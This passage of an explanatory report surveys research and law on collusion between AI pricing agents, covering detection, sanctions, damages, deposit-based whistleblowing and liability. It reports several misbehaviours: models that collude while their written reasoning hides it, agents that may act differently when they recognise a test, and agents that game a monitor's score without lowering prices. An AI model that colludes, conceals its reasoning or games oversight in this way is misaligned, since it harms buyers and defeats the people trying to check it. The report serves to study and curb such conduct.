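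Comparing bidders with one another removes the blind spot in simulations, where the correlation is easy to detect. In a real market, honest bidders may already be correlated. Xu and colleagues studied 24 days of auctions in which specialised firms bid to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. To flag only 5% of lawful pairs, a screen would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, and more data wouldn't lower it. Many of the most similar bidders belonged to a single operator, which is legal.

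The researchers suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of bidding identities. When they grouped 40 bidding identities by operator, they found 23 operators. The grouping raised a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of each bidder's share, from 0.07 to 0.23. These figures cover a single day, and the labels don't identify every operator. A record of contracts would improve the count, since a regulator could count agents as one if they had contracted to act together.

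The coordination in the proof is also less stable than a signed contract, because a bidder that knows the shared pattern can earn more by departing from it and nothing in the scheme punishes this. A contract that raises every seller's price is easier to detect than this coordination if the auditor knows roughly what the competitive price would be.

Reading the agents' reasoning is the least reliable of these checks, since even a model that explains its prices accurately may collude. In Lee and Park's experiment with two sellers, Mistral 7B earned more than the competitive profit, but a word search found no cooperative language in its reasoning or that of any other open-source model. They therefore recommend reading agents' reasoning only alongside audits of market outcomes. They also suggest testing how agents respond to hypothetical moves by a rival, though an agent that recognises the test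 might behave differently.

### Making collusion less profitable

Like a cartel's own fines, an authority's sanctions have to be larger when detection is less likely. Each seller in the Cournot example gains 200 from an even contract, so if the authority catches one such contract in four, the sanction has to be at least 800.

#### Enforced rules and written rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced sanctions with an instruction not to collude. Two language-model firms repeatedly chose how much to sell of two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. The researchers ran 90 games under each of three conditions: no rules, a ban on collusion in the prompt, and a "governance graph" that enforced sanctions.

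The graph is a public list of the states a firm can be in, such as warned, fined or suspended, and the events that move it between them. A program checks sales against fixed thresholds for signs that the firms are dividing the market. It first warns a firm, then takes 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and can suspend the firm. Firms can return to good standing by competing again.

Severe market division occurred in 50% of games without rules, 44% with the written ban and 6% with enforcement. The written ban made GPT-5 Mini divide the market more. Enforcement helped in all six combinations of models. But the threat alone wasn't enough, since the program acted in 81 of the 90 games and imposed 427 fines.

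The result doesn't show that buyers gained. The program penalised the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could lower their score without lowering their prices. An outcome can also score as severe collusion when buyers pay less than they would at the Cournot equilibrium. The experiment copied its market from Lin and colleagues, in whose study one firm often sold about 80 units of a product and the other about 5. The demand formula gives a price of 57.5 for those 85 units, below the Cournot equilibrium price of about 63.3.

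#### Damages and a new competitor

Penalties can depend on the price. In the two-seller Cournot example, suppose the sellers expect to repay part of the overcharge, which is the amount above 40 that buyers pay on each unit. If they expect to repay a third of it, their most profitable price falls from 60 to 50. If they expect to repay half, it falls to 40 and the contract gains them nothing. They would expect to repay half if an authority caught one cartel in six and collected three times the overcharge. If the sellers instead expected a fixed fine of less than 400, they would still charge 60.

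*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested damages with two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 in the simulated market used in most pricing experiments. In each period, a program reduced a seller's profit by its accumulated overcharge multiplied by a probability of detection, which rose with the market price. The models saw the reduced profit but not the formula. Garra also tried a warning in the prompt and a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive price of $1.47.

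The table shows the results for the prompt that had produced the highest prices. On the index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Intervention | Average price | Competitive price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt | $1.58 | $1.47 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.47 | 0.08 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | $1.38 | −0.37 |

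The ranking fits the governance-graph experiment, though here the warning helped somewhat. Each figure comes from only seven runs of one model. With the second of Fish and colleagues' two prompts, prices were already below the competitive level, so the interventions had less to correct.

Such damages would probably also be effective against a binding contract, because they depend on the price, not on how sellers maintain it. But Garra could calculate the competitive price from a known demand formula, while a real authority would have to estimate it, and a long-running cartel can distort the estimate, as in Ticino.

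The third seller had the largest effect, but Garra notes that it is an actual market participant, not a light form of regulation. The third seller also pushed prices below the competitive level, which a real entrant might not be able to afford for long. Sellers might also pay a real entrant to stay away, as in the Cournot example.

Penalties may be less effective once agents have learned to collude. Cahyono deducted 10 points whenever a model accepted work without seeing the complete log. Pairs that had already colluded still broke the rule together in 66% to 100% of episodes. A message explaining the violation cut this to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% and 86% for the other two models. The penalty may have been too small, since a correct acceptance also earned 10 points.

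#### Paying agents to report one another

An authority can pay a member of a colluding group to reveal the collusion instead of detecting it itself. In *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), every agent pays a deposit when it joins a system. If an agent reports a collusive plan and the system's manager confirms the report, that agent receives the deposits of the group's other members.

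If two agents would each earn 50 by colluding, a deposit slightly above 50 makes reporting more profitable. With five agents, a deposit slightly above 12.50 is enough, because the reporter collects the other four agents' deposits. A reporter also puts up a second deposit, which it loses if the report is false. It has to report before the group carries out the plan, because otherwise it could profit from the collusion and then claim the reward as well.

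Colluders can respond with their own contract, which requires collateral from each member and confiscates it from anyone who reports. This removes the incentive to report if the collateral exceeds the reward. Liu and colleagues counter this by making reports anonymous, using a signature that proves only that someone in a given group signed.

Anonymity doesn't protect a reporter in a cartel of two, since the other member knows who reported. In a larger cartel, the contract could require every member to forfeit their collateral after any report, so nobody would need to identify the reporter. Binding contracts between colluders would therefore weaken this safeguard, unless the reward for reporting was larger than any collateral they could afford.

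Liu and colleagues tested their method with AI agents that control machines such as robots, in simulations and in the real world. They report that it suppressed collusion and that the system performed about as well as one without colluders. The method also needs a manager that can verify a report by watching whether the accused agents act as described. Verification may be easier for a blocked road than for a price increase, which could have other causes.

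All sanctions depend on the agent having a lasting identity. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that a developer could retire a punished agent and release a slightly altered copy with a clean record. Deposits are less vulnerable to this than fines imposed later, because the authority already holds the money.

### Who has agreed when agents sign?

Competition law mainly targets agreements, so a recorded contract is easier to prosecute than tacit collusion. The US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and each requires an agreement between independent actors. According to the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, this requirement has long made it hard to act against a few sellers who keep prices high without communicating.

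If a firm tells its agent to sign a price-fixing contract, or approves one, the firm itself has agreed to fix prices, using the agent as a tool. The case is less clear if two firms authorise their agents to sign any profitable contract and the agents then fix prices. Hovenkamp notes that the Act doesn't specify who must agree, but also writes that liability for algorithmic collusion depends on what the human participants agreed to do. Under that test, a firm that never saw the contract's terms might argue that it made no agreement.

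Two recent cases suggest that binding terms would count against the firms. In the RealPage litigation, landlords allegedly gave private data to a software company and agreed to charge the rents its program recommended. Each landlord had an agreement with the company even if it had none with the other landlords. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotels usually followed a program's recommendations but didn't have to, and in 2025 a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement. Hovenkamp thinks that decision was wrong. A contract that fines a seller for charging less is closer to the RealPage claims, since the seller has given up its freedom to choose a price.

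A platform that supplies such contracts could also be liable, since US law can treat the organiser of a cartel as a party to it. California now bans anyone from distributing a common pricing algorithm if they coerce others into adopting its recommended prices. An automatic fine for undercutting might count as coercion, though Hovenkamp doesn't discuss that case.

European law does not require a formal agreement to establish collusion. *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Linsey McCallum, the acting head of the EU's antitrust department, considers it enough to show an exchange of sensitive information or a "concerted" practice. Her staff were reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale and had found some suspicious contacts.

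A firm can also become liable by staying silent. Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* describes the Eturas case, in which a booking platform told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the cap could be liable unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. A firm that sees a price-fixing contract in its agent's records and does nothing would probably be in a similar position. Liability is harder to decide when the firm never looked at the records. *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says* (Comte, Crofts and Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the European Commission's chief competition economist called for "serious reflections" on agents that collude on their own initiative.

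*AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains that the legal ban on collusion applies only if there is an agreement or concerted practice between businesses. But the CMA may be able to remedy harmful coordination through a market investigation, without proving that the businesses had any common understanding. Such an investigation could cover both tacit collusion and contracts that agents signed unsupervised.

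The CMA also advises firms to test their prompts and consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Given the results for written bans and warnings, a firm that follows only this part of the advice might still have an agent that colludes. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including those run through algorithms, and has extended leniency to firms that confess to sharing sensitive information through a common algorithm.

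None of these rules helps a principal whose own agents contract against it. Agents that belong to one firm aren't independent businesses, so competition law would normally leave the matter to the firm. This is an inference from the law's requirement that the parties be independent.

### What restrictions would cost

Strict rules would also stop harmless agreements. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that harsh penalties could make agents so cautious that they avoid useful cooperation. Even rivals can have good reasons to deal with each other. Hovenkamp points out that markets often work better when sellers have reliable information about market conditions, and US courts don't usually treat exchanging this information as illegal in itself.

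Regulators are also wary of writing new rules too early. The French Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* (2026) notes that collusion could become a risk in online commerce if agents take part in price negotiations, but recommends that authorities enforce existing law first and start with non-binding guidance where something new is needed. A July 2026 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Forkast, found no US federal guidance specifically on AI agents.

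How much a restriction gives up depends on its form. In the earlier example, a seller pays a rival with higher costs to stay out of the market. The deal raises the two sellers' combined profit by 700 and costs buyers 650, so a ban on payments between competitors would give up a total gain of 50. If the deal instead required the buyers' consent, the sellers could pay them the 650 and still gain 50. But someone would have to work out how much the buyers lose, and the sellers, who know their own costs best, would have an incentive to understate that loss.
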